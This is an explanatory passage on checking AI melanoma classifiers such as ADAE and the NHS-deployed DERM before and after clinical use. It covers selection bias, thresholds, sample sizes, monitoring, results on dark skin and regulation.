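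Two columns of this table are partly reconstructed. The published version lists 123, 93 and 55 melanomas for hospitals 2, 4 and 7, but the percentages in the same rows fit only 55, 123 and 93. Heinlein and colleagues also report results by camera, and their lesion and melanoma totals for each camera exactly match the totals for these groups of hospitals.

Hospital 3 is the exception in the table, and the camera does not explain this, since hospitals 1 and 2 used the same set-up and had AUCs above 0.9. Heinlein and colleagues point to its larger lesions, older patients and higher share of lesions without pigment (10.6%, compared with 2.1% elsewhere). ADAE's AUC on unpigmented lesions was only 0.673 across the study. ADAE's specificity at hospital 3 is also very uncertain, because the hospital had just 27 lesions that were not melanoma, of which ADAE left 9 unflagged.

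Except at hospital 3, ADAE's ranking held up well in hospitals and with cameras that were new to it. Its AUC was higher in Germany than in New York, where it was 0.857, but the German lesions were probably easier to classify. More than a third of the German melanomas were over 15 mm across. ADAE caught 72% of the 76 melanomas that were 6 mm or smaller and 95% of the larger ones.

Sensitivity at this threshold also exceeded the target. Hospital 8 used a fourth camera set-up that none of the test hospitals had, so this is a fair test of moving a threshold between cameras. But the threshold came from one German university hospital and was applied to seven others that select lesions in much the same way. Neither study tested the challenge's 95% threshold at a hospital outside the training data.

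### Comparisons with dermatologists

In New York, the dermatologists estimated each lesion's chance of being melanoma, with an AUC of 0.780 compared with ADAE's 0.857. After they saw ADAE's score, their AUC rose to 0.816. They also said what they would do if they could change their plan, although every lesion still went to biopsy.

They would have skipped the biopsy for 4 melanomas and 171 other lesions. If they had simply followed the threshold, they would have skipped it for 3 melanomas and 190 others. ADAE had flagged 3 of the 4 melanomas they would have left in place. Most of the 175 lesions would have had monitoring or another non-invasive test instead, but 2 invasive melanomas would have gone to routine follow-up.

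The German doctors recorded a diagnosis for each lesion, and their results can be combined with ADAE's:

| Rule | Melanomas flagged, of 653 | Other lesions left unflagged, of 918 |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor's diagnosis | 479 (73%) | 760 (83%) |
| ADAE | 602 (92%) | 618 (67%) |
| Flag if either does | 623 (95%) | 545 (59%) |
| Flag only if both do | 458 (70%) | 833 (91%) |

Heinlein and colleagues report the 95% and the 91% together as evidence that doctors and the program could do better jointly than alone. These percentages are the best figures from two opposite rules, and no single rule achieves both. The doctors may still gain from the program if they know when to trust it, but these figures do not show that.

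Balanced accuracy was 79.8% for ADAE and 78.1% for the doctors, with overlapping confidence intervals. The paper reports a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴⁵ for this 1.7-point difference. The team ran the significance test on 1,000 random resamplings of the same lesions. The p-value of 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶⁵ that recurs throughout the paper is the smallest the test can return for 1,000 pairs, and it would be just as small in a much smaller study if the same side scored higher in every resampling.

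A deeper problem with both comparisons is that the dermatologists chose the lesions. They had already dismissed the harmless-looking ones, leaving the cases they found hard. The program had no part in that choice, so the selection removes more of the doctors' easy successes than of the program's. On the other hand, a melanoma that no doctor suspected never entered the study and could not count against them. The German doctors also removed the melanomas they had diagnosed as something else, so the figure of 73% does not mean that they missed the rest.

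### The 2018 winner in Sydney and Vienna

Menzies, Sinz and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of humans versus mobile phone-powered artificial intelligence*, tested two programs on phones with a simple optical attachment, a new one that sorts lesions into seven diagnoses and one they call the ISIC algorithm. Matin and Dinnes (2023), in *Diagnosis of suspicious pigmented lesions in specialist settings with artificial intelligence*, identify the ISIC algorithm as the winner of the 2018 challenge, so this trial did not test ADAE.

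The main part of the trial covered 172 suspicious pigmented lesions that doctors were about to biopsy or remove, 84 of which were malignant. Specialists diagnosed 73% of the lesions correctly, the new program 74%, the ISIC algorithm 61% and junior doctors 52%. The ISIC algorithm had beaten experts in the earlier online study of the 2018 challenge, and Menzies and colleagues conclude that such results should be applied in practice with caution.

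It was probably weak at detecting melanoma. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics* (Laiouar-Pedari, Kühn and colleagues, 2026), a review of 11 prospective studies, lists specificities of 94.0% and 98.3% for the two programs in this trial. The lowest sensitivity of any program in the review is 16.4%, which matches detecting 9 of the trial's 55 melanomas. If that figure belongs to the ISIC algorithm, the algorithm missed 46 melanomas and raised 2 false alarms.

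A program can get a result like that even if it ranks lesions well. Each program in the trial returned its most probable diagnosis. Two thirds of the 2018 challenge's training images are moles and 11% are melanomas, whereas 32% of the trial's lesions were melanomas. A program that had learned the training proportions would tend to answer "mole" when uncertain. Adjusting for the proportion of melanomas in the trial, or flagging melanoma at a lower probability, might have caught many of the missed cases.

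### Lesions that nobody biopsied

The trial's second part had a rarer and in some ways more informative design. Menzies and colleagues examined 5,696 pigmented lesions from the whole skin of 66 high-risk patients, and 18 were malignant. The programs classified each lesion as one to dismiss, monitor or biopsy. The best version of the new program was right about 0.5 percentage points less often than specialists. That difference is about 28 lesions in a group with 18 cancers, and a program that dismissed every lesion would have been right for 99.7% of them.

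PROVE-AI and the German study include only lesions that doctors had already decided to remove, so their results apply to a doctor who has made that decision and wants a second opinion. Marchetti and colleagues intended this use. Matin and Dinnes doubt that a program used on its own has a clear role at that point.

Suppose a dermatologist examines 1,000 lesions and biopsies 100, of which 15 are melanomas. A program flags 14 of the 15 and leaves 32 of the other 85 unflagged, giving a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 38%, similar to the results in PROVE-AI. Suppose also that 2 of the 900 lesions not biopsied are melanomas that the dermatologist overlooked. The program's sensitivity over all 1,000 lesions is then 82% if it flags neither of them and 94% if it flags both.

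The false alarms are even harder to predict. If the program flags 5% of the 898 benign lesions that the dermatologist dismissed, it adds 45 false alarms and overall specificity is 90%. If it flags 60%, it adds 539 and overall specificity is 40%. A study of biopsied lesions gives the same result in either case because it excludes the lesions the dermatologist dismissed.

ADAE's high AUC on the full challenge set suggests that it gives most unbiopsied lesions low scores, so the lower figure is more plausible. But the images in that test came from the hospitals that had supplied ADAE's training images, plus one other. Testing it on new unbiopsied lesions is a more direct check. *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* (2025) ran ADAE on 587 such lesions, with 91 to 110 from each of the six standard skin types. This set can reveal false alarms on dark skin, which PROVE-AI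 could not, because none of its patients with skin types V and VI had biopsies. The set contains no melanomas, so it cannot be used to measure sensitivity.

Laiouar-Pedari and colleagues found the same restriction in 9 of their 11 studies and expect it to make sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. In their pooled results, the programs had a sensitivity of 80.9% and a specificity of 75.6%, compared with 78.6% and 75.3% for dermatologists. The programs' individual specificities range from 37.4% for ADAE to 98.3% in the Menzies trial, at thresholds chosen for different purposes, so the pooled specificity does not describe any one of them. The pooled results exclude ADAE's German results because the team collected the images prospectively but analysed them with the program afterwards.

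Only one of the 11 studies reported sensitivity and specificity for dermatologists working with a program. Randomised trials, which could show whether patients benefit, are also scarce. In *The Evolving Role of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, Ivanovic, Popa and colleagues (2026) count three among 30 studies, one of them on acne.

Memorial Sloan Kettering has published the 603 PROVE-AI images, with their diagnoses, in the ISIC archive. Other teams can use them to compare a new classifier with ADAE on the same patients. However, a team that downloads the whole archive may include these images in its training data, and they would then no longer be a valid test of its classifier.

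## Checking a classifier before using it in a new clinic

At the same threshold, ADAE flagged 55% of the benign lesions from one New York dermatologist's patients and all of those from a colleague's patients. A clinic thinking of buying a classifier therefore cannot predict its own false-alarm rate from a published average. It can ask the supplier for the details behind the average and test the program on its own patients before any doctor acts on the results.

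Many British hospitals, for example, use DERM (Deep Ensemble for Recognition of Malignancy), a commercial program from the company Skin Analytics, to sort patients whose family doctors suspect skin cancer. A photographer or healthcare assistant takes a dermoscopic picture with a smartphone and a lens attachment. DERM labels the lesion as one of three cancers, a precancer, an atypical mole or benign, and the hospital can discharge a patient if DERM labels all their lesions benign. According to *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026), 25 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, already use DERM, and all 18 in South East England will use it from autumn 2026.

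### Questions for the supplier

A supplier should be able to list the clinics that provided the training images, with the cameras used and the number of melanomas and benign lesions from each. From this list, a clinic can calculate how well the source alone would predict the diagnosis, as for the ten ISIC sources. Little has been published about DERM's training images. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* (Thomas, Hyde and colleagues, 2023) describes the phones, the lens and the hospitals that used the program, but not its training images, so it is unclear whether any came from ISIC. Three of the six authors work for Skin Analytics.

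A clinic needs to check a classifier's exclusions as well as its training data. DERM is not meant for open ulcers, lesions over 15 mm, lesions under hair or tattoos, or those on the palms, soles, nails and mucous membranes. Between July 2021 and October 2022 it assessed 75% of the 14,500 patients at two trusts. A later breakdown by Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2024), in *Response*, puts the share left out at 26% in Birmingham and 16% in rural West Suffolk. Those patients went straight to a dermatologist, which is safe, but a hospital that expects the program to save a quarter of its appointments needs to know how many of its own patients qualify.

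The clinic should also ask which lesions the supplier left out when calculating accuracy. DERM's published specificity in Birmingham was 73%, a figure that did not count atypical moles as benign. Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024), in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, point out that DERM classified only 78 of 193 such moles as non-malignant. Counting them as benign would lower the specificity to 70% at most. Thomas and colleagues reply that the hospitals had agreed to keep atypical moles on the urgent pathway, and that pathologists often disagree about them. A clinic that wants specialists to see these moles can accept leaving them out, but one that wants fewer referrals should use the lower figure.

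The camera also matters. The Birmingham and West Suffolk results come from two iPhone models and one type of polarised lens. Skin Analytics (2026) has since announced DERM Zero, a version certified for a standard smartphone. Accuracy with a dermoscopic lens is poor evidence of accuracy without one, so a buyer should ask for separate results for DERM Zero.

Finally, the supplier should give results for each hospital that was absent from the training data, with the number of melanomas in each row. Thomas and colleagues did publish results by hospital, for two versions of the program:

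| Version and trust | Melanomas labelled melanoma | 95% confidence interval | Benign lesions labelled benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, Birmingham | 133 of 140 (95%) | 90–98% | 49% |
| A, West Suffolk | 32 of 33 (97%) | 85–99% | 41% |
| B, Birmingham | 58 of 58 (100%) | 94–100% | 73% |
| B, West Suffolk | 18 of 18 (100%) | 82–100% | 70% |

The company had fixed each version's thresholds in advance, aiming to catch at least 95% of melanomas. The share of benign lesions that version A cleared was 9 percentage points lower in West Suffolk than in Birmingham, a gap too large to be explained by chance. Both sites used the same equipment, but 45% of the West Suffolk lesions were on patients aged 70 or over, compared with 34% in Birmingham. Age is a plausible explanation, since ADAE also raised more false alarms in older patients. With version B, the gap between the sites was small enough to be due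 to chance.

The update made DERM refer a smaller share of the lesions that needed referral, including precancers and atypical moles. This share, which the melanoma column does not show, fell from 93% to 87% in Birmingham and from 95% to 90% in West Suffolk. A clinic should ask for both the old and new figures whenever the supplier changes the model or its thresholds.

Some headline measures, such as negative predictive value, are too easy to satisfy. This is the share of lesions cleared of melanoma that are free of it. NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024) proposes a target of 99%, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists in face-to-face clinics and 99.8% for DERM. But most lesions are not melanomas, so even a poor classifier can score highly. Skin Analytics' *Over 260,000 patients assessed across the UK* refers to an analysis of 33,693 lesions,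 835 of them melanomas. A program that cleared half of these lesions could miss 168 melanomas, about a fifth of the total, and still meet the 99% target.

### A local check, step by step

The safest way to start is a silent run, in which the program scores every eligible lesion from consecutive patients while doctors diagnose and treat them as before, without seeing the scores. Including every patient in order stops staff from choosing the interesting cases. Staff should also record each picture that the program could not process, because those patients will still need an appointment.

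DERM's published figures come from live use, where the dermatologists who made the reference diagnoses could see its label. Thomas and colleagues think this is unlikely to have biased the results, since doctors are generally sceptical of AI. If the label did influence some of them, DERM would look more accurate than it is.

The clinic next needs a reference diagnosis for each lesion. Pathology provides one for most biopsied lesions, but the others need follow-up. A melanoma that both the doctor and the classifier missed counts as a correct "benign" result until it is diagnosed. The clinic should search its records some months later for patients who returned with the same lesion, and check a cancer registry for those who went elsewhere. It should keep doubtful diagnoses in the data as a separate group.

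Biopsied lesions already have diagnoses, but testing a classifier only on them can understate its specificity. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports DERM's results on biopsied lesions from its first three months at an NHS trust in North West England. Sensitivity for skin cancer was 95.3%, but specificity was only 21%, far below the 70–73% for version B in the table. The hospitals and their patients differ, but the choice of lesions probably explains much of the gap, because most harmless lesions that DERM labelled benign were never biopsied and so were left out of the specificity calculation.

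Once the clinic has the scores and diagnoses, it can reset the threshold. To flag at least 95% of 73 melanomas, it can miss no more than three. The threshold then depends on the few lowest-scoring melanomas, and one doubtful pathology report could change it. A threshold also performs better on the cases used to set it than on new ones, so the clinic needs to test it on a second group of patients. A clinic with few melanomas may be better off keeping the supplier's threshold and only checking it.

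Hospitals that use DERM can also adjust by agreeing with the company what happens to patients with each label. In Earnshaw's study, three lesions that DERM had labelled actinic keratosis turned out to be cancers, one of them an invasive melanoma. Doctors caught all three because the trust referred patients with that label to a dermatologist. A hospital that put those patients in a slow queue would have had a worse result with the same software.

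Recalibration matters if doctors will see a probability. About one in ten lesions with scores near 10% should be melanoma. A reasonable first correction is to adjust every score to the local melanoma rate, using the same arithmetic as in CoPA. This needs little more than a count of local melanomas. Checking whether high and low scores need different corrections requires many more local melanomas.

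Monitoring continues for as long as the clinic uses the program, and it reveals a change in the number of flagged lesions much sooner than a fall in sensitivity. If a clinic photographs 100 lesions a week and the program normally flags 40, chance alone will rarely take that number below 30 or above 50. If a new camera pushes it to 60, staff can see the change within a week. At a prevalence of 1.8%, the same clinic sees about 94 melanomas a year. If sensitivity fell from 95% to 85%, the program would miss about 14 of them instead of 5, and staff would notice only if someone was tracing the missed cases.

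Routine audits at the two trusts using DERM found that staff had taken a few pictures with an unapproved, non-polarised lens. Thomas and colleagues recommend agreeing the monitoring plan before the program goes live, investigating every missed cancer, and publishing regular performance reports. For missed cancers, they had three dermatologists and an AI expert review the images and pathology reports to decide whether the program had failed or should never have been given the lesion to assess.

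### How many melanomas a check needs

The number of melanomas decides how precisely a clinic can measure sensitivity. For an expected sensitivity *p* and a margin of error *d*, the usual approximation is

*n* = 1.96² · *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²,

where 1.96 is the number of standard errors that gives 95% confidence. For a sensitivity of 95% and a margin of 5 points, *n* = 3.84 × 0.95 × 0.05 / 0.0025, or 73 melanomas. At the 2020 challenge set's prevalence of 1.8%, a clinic would have to photograph about 4,100 consecutive lesions to find them.

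Even this estimate is optimistic, because the formula assumes that the error is the same in both directions, but sensitivity cannot exceed 100%. If a program catches 69 of 73 melanomas, a better interval runs from about 87% to 98%. To raise the lower end to 90%, the clinic needs about 140 melanomas, as in the first row of the DERM table, which means about 7,800 lesions in total.

False alarms are much easier to measure than missed melanomas. About 380 benign lesions are enough to estimate specificity to within 5 points, whatever its value. A clinic could know its false-alarm rate after a month or two while still knowing very little about how many melanomas the classifier misses.

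The process can be slow and expensive. West Suffolk's two rows in the table add up to 51 melanomas over 16 months, so collecting 73 there would take nearly two years. The company also replaced version A after nine months, so the count had to start again from zero for version B. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) lists DERM's price as £30 per referral. At that price, a silent run on 4,100 patients would cost £123,000, not counting dermatologists' time, unless the supplier waived the fee.

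### Pooling, enriching and sampling

Hospitals can collect enough melanomas sooner by pooling their results. West Suffolk's detection of 18 out of 18 melanomas is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 82%. Adding Birmingham's 58 out of 58 raises that lower limit to 95%. The 835 melanomas in the company's larger analysis would give a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points.

An average across hospitals can hide poor performance at one of them. Suppose ten hospitals each see 73 melanomas, and the classifier catches 96% of them at nine hospitals and 80% at the tenth. The pooled sensitivity is 94.4%, but a table by hospital would show about 15 missed melanomas at the tenth and about 3 at each of the others. If each hospital had only 18 melanomas, the classifier would miss about 4 at the tenth and about 1 at each of the others, and those numbers would be too small to be sure the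 difference was real.

A clinic can test a classifier on hundreds of images instead of thousands by enriching its sample, which means taking every melanoma it photographed in the past few years and adding a few hundred randomly chosen benign lesions. The benign lesions should come from the same months and the same equipment as the melanomas. If the melanomas come from an old camera and the benign lesions from a new one, the test confounds camera with diagnosis. The test also leaves out melanomas that doctors overlook, because every archived melanoma is one that a doctor recognised. Finally, the sample's melanoma rate is artificially high, so the clinic has to recalculate the share of correct alarms using its true rate.

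A third way to save work is to check only some of the unflagged lesions, but this is risky. Suppose a program leaves 3,000 lesions unflagged, 4 of which are melanomas, and dermatologists review a random 300 of them. About two times in three they will find no melanoma and may conclude that the program misses none. If they find one, they will estimate that the program missed ten, which puts the estimated sensitivity well below the true one. A small review can reveal gross failures but cannot measure sensitivity.

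### The dispute over DERM's results

Anderson and colleagues question DERM's figures because they suspect that many patients seen under version B were still waiting for a biopsy or its result, a problem any clinic could run into. The share of patients with a recorded skin cancer fell from 15.9% under version A to 8.0% under version B in Birmingham, and from 15.5% to 9.7% in West Suffolk. Cancer is unlikely to have become that much rarer in both places at once.

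Thomas and colleagues reply that they did not count waiting patients as benign, but concede that complete follow-up might reveal more missed cancers. This weakens the 76 out of 76 result for version B. Patients the program flagged are on their way to a diagnosis, while a cancer it missed may take months to be found. The earliest results from any new site will therefore tend to overstate the program's accuracy.

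Earnshaw and colleagues, who are NHS dermatologists, studied what human review adds. At their trust, a dermatologist checks the pictures of every patient whom DERM would discharge. In 311 such reviews of lesions that DERM had been able to label, the dermatologists discharged 231 patients and sent 80 to a clinic, where 35 had biopsies. Four of these patients had cancers that DERM had labelled benign: three basal cell carcinomas and one squamous cell carcinoma. There could have been more missed cancers, because the 231 discharged patients had no biopsy.

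The study concludes that removing the human check may be premature, although DERM's sensitivity on the biopsied lesions was higher than the dermatologists' 88.5%. That comparison is unfair to the dermatologists, who had been suspicious enough to send those lesions for biopsy even when they listed another diagnosis first.

NICE advises the NHS on which treatments and devices to use. Its draft guidance, *AI technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2024), called for more research before the NHS used the AI device DERM. The final guidance of May 2025 allows hospitals to use DERM for three years while its manufacturer collects evidence, provided that the hospitals monitor its accuracy and have a professional review lesions on black or brown skin.

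The evidence behind that decision was extensive but incomplete. Company data from NHS services gave a sensitivity of 97% for cancer and 95% for melanoma, but only 27,747 of the 85,955 lesions had been assessed by a recent version of DERM and had a usable final diagnosis. NICE found no sign that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do, though neither of the two main comparative studies tested whether DERM and dermatologists were equivalent. DERM's specificity was 45% in one of these studies and 73% in the other.

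### Patients with dark skin

A local check is weakest for the patients who are worst represented in the training data. Khalkhali, Lee and colleagues (2025) report in *MST-AI* that the ISIC datasets have no labels for race, ethnicity or skin colour, so nobody can simply count the images of dark skin. Melanoma is rarer in dark-skinned people but often more advanced at diagnosis. In US figures they cite, the cancer had already spread by diagnosis in 34% of non-Hispanic Black patients, compared with 13% of non-Hispanic white patients.

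DERM cleared a smaller share of benign lesions on dark skin than it did overall. Among the lesions with a final diagnosis, 94 were on patients with Fitzpatrick skin types V and VI, the two darkest of six. Of these, 88 were benign, and DERM cleared 39 (44%). Across all patients, version A cleared 48% of benign lesions and version B cleared 73%. Version B assessed about two thirds of the lesions on dark skin, so DERM would have cleared about 65% of the benign ones if it had worked equally well on these patients. The confidence interval for the 44% is 34% to 55%, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Staff had not recorded skin type for 44% of all the lesions, and the patients may have differed in other ways, but the result is a good reason to expect more false alarms on dark skin.

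Missed melanomas would be worse, but the 94 lesions included no melanomas, so they can't be used to estimate how often the program misses them. NICE reports that newer company data showed no missed cancers in these patients but considers the numbers too small. If a group had 30 cancers and the program caught every one, the true miss rate could still be about 10%.

Collecting enough melanomas from Black and Asian patients to test a classifier would take a long time. NICE cites an estimate that these groups account for fewer than 0.5% of British skin cancer diagnoses. If their share of melanomas is similar, a national sample would need at least 14,600 melanomas to include 73 from these groups. DERM also excludes lesions on the palms, soles and nails, where dark-skinned people are most likely to develop melanoma. Dermatologists see patients with these lesions directly, which protects them, but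 DERM cannot help with many of the melanomas that dark-skinned people get.

The MST-AI program removes the dark frame and the lesion from an ISIC image and matches the remaining skin to the Monk scale, a set of reference skin tones. Its ranking of images correlated at 0.69 with human annotations, which is good enough to find candidates for a dataset with more balanced skin tones. But cameras and colour correction differ between ISIC sources, so the estimated skin tone may partly reflect the clinic's lighting. Stanford's Diverse Dermatology Images set has 656 pathology-confirmed images, 207 of them of skin types V and VI. These are ordinary photographs, so the set is a poor test for a dermoscopic classifier.

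In Britain, NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025), as revised in March 2026, lists accuracy on skin types V and VI as essential evidence for any permanent recommendation. The committee's clinical experts also want studies to measure skin colour with a spectrophotometer, because it measures melanin more accurately than the Fitzpatrick scale. Evidence is even scarcer for poorer countries. Ivanovic and colleagues found that nearly half of the 30 studies in their review were European and that studies from low- and middle-income countries were lacking, with India the only clear exception.

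### What regulators require

A regulator approves a product for an intended use, and a hospital should not treat that approval as a test of the program on its own patients. The NHS requires a program that discharges patients without a doctor to have either a British Class IIa or a European Class III certificate. DERM has held the British certificate since 2022 and now also has the European one, which is for the highest European risk class.

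European device law requires manufacturers to evaluate a product clinically and to keep collecting data after they sell it. The EU's AI Act comes closer to requiring tests across sites, because the training and test data of high-risk systems must take account of the places and settings where people will use them. This requirement does not yet apply to medical devices.

Thomas and colleagues noted in 2023 that British and American regulators require monitoring after sale, but do not specify what data to collect, how often to collect them, or how to analyse them. Suppliers can therefore comply in very different ways, so two companies' monitoring figures may not be comparable.

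Medical Device Network's *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics DERM AI melanoma tool* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared DermaSensor in January 2024, after a study of over 1,000 patients at 22 centres. The device helps doctors decide whether to refer a patient aged 40 or over to a dermatologist. It caught 96% of 224 skin cancers, with a margin of error under 3 percentage points. That is an average of about ten cancers per centre, enough to estimate the device's overall detection rate but far too few to estimate its rate at any single centre with much precision.

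### Local validation or broad evidence

Doctors, companies and health authorities disagree about how much checking each hospital should do itself. Thomas and colleagues argue that good results at two different trusts are enough to let DERM work without a second reading by a human. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* states that the company must produce the evidence for NICE and that individual hospitals need not take part. Earnshaw's and Anderson's groups are unconvinced that DERM is ready to work alone.

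NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to consider starting with a second reading by a clinician and to move to autonomous use once there is "local confidence". It does not specify how many patients or cancers that takes. NICE's plan recommends studying hospitals that differ in type, ethnic mix, staffing and who takes the pictures.

The disagreement over local validation is about whether accuracy differs between hospitals by more than the margin of error of one hospital's test. Supporters can point to real differences. ADAE's AUC was 0.775 at one German hospital and near or above 0.9 at most of the others, and DERM's false-alarm rates differed between Birmingham and West Suffolk. But a small hospital that sees 18 melanomas in a year of testing learns little about sensitivity, however carefully it works. Requiring every hospital to find 73 melanomas would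 restrict such programs to large centres, and each software update would require a new test.

Each hospital can measure its own rates of false alarms, unusable pictures and ineligible patients within a few months, and these were the measures that differed most between the DERM trusts. Sensitivity has to be estimated from many hospitals' data combined, with each hospital's results listed separately so that low sensitivity at one has a chance of being noticed.

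Until those figures exist, a clinic can use second readings, which the company sells for £17 each. At that rate, the 311 second readings in Earnshaw's study would cost about £5,300, or roughly £1,300 for each cancer that DERM had labelled benign, not counting the 80 extra appointments and 35 biopsies.
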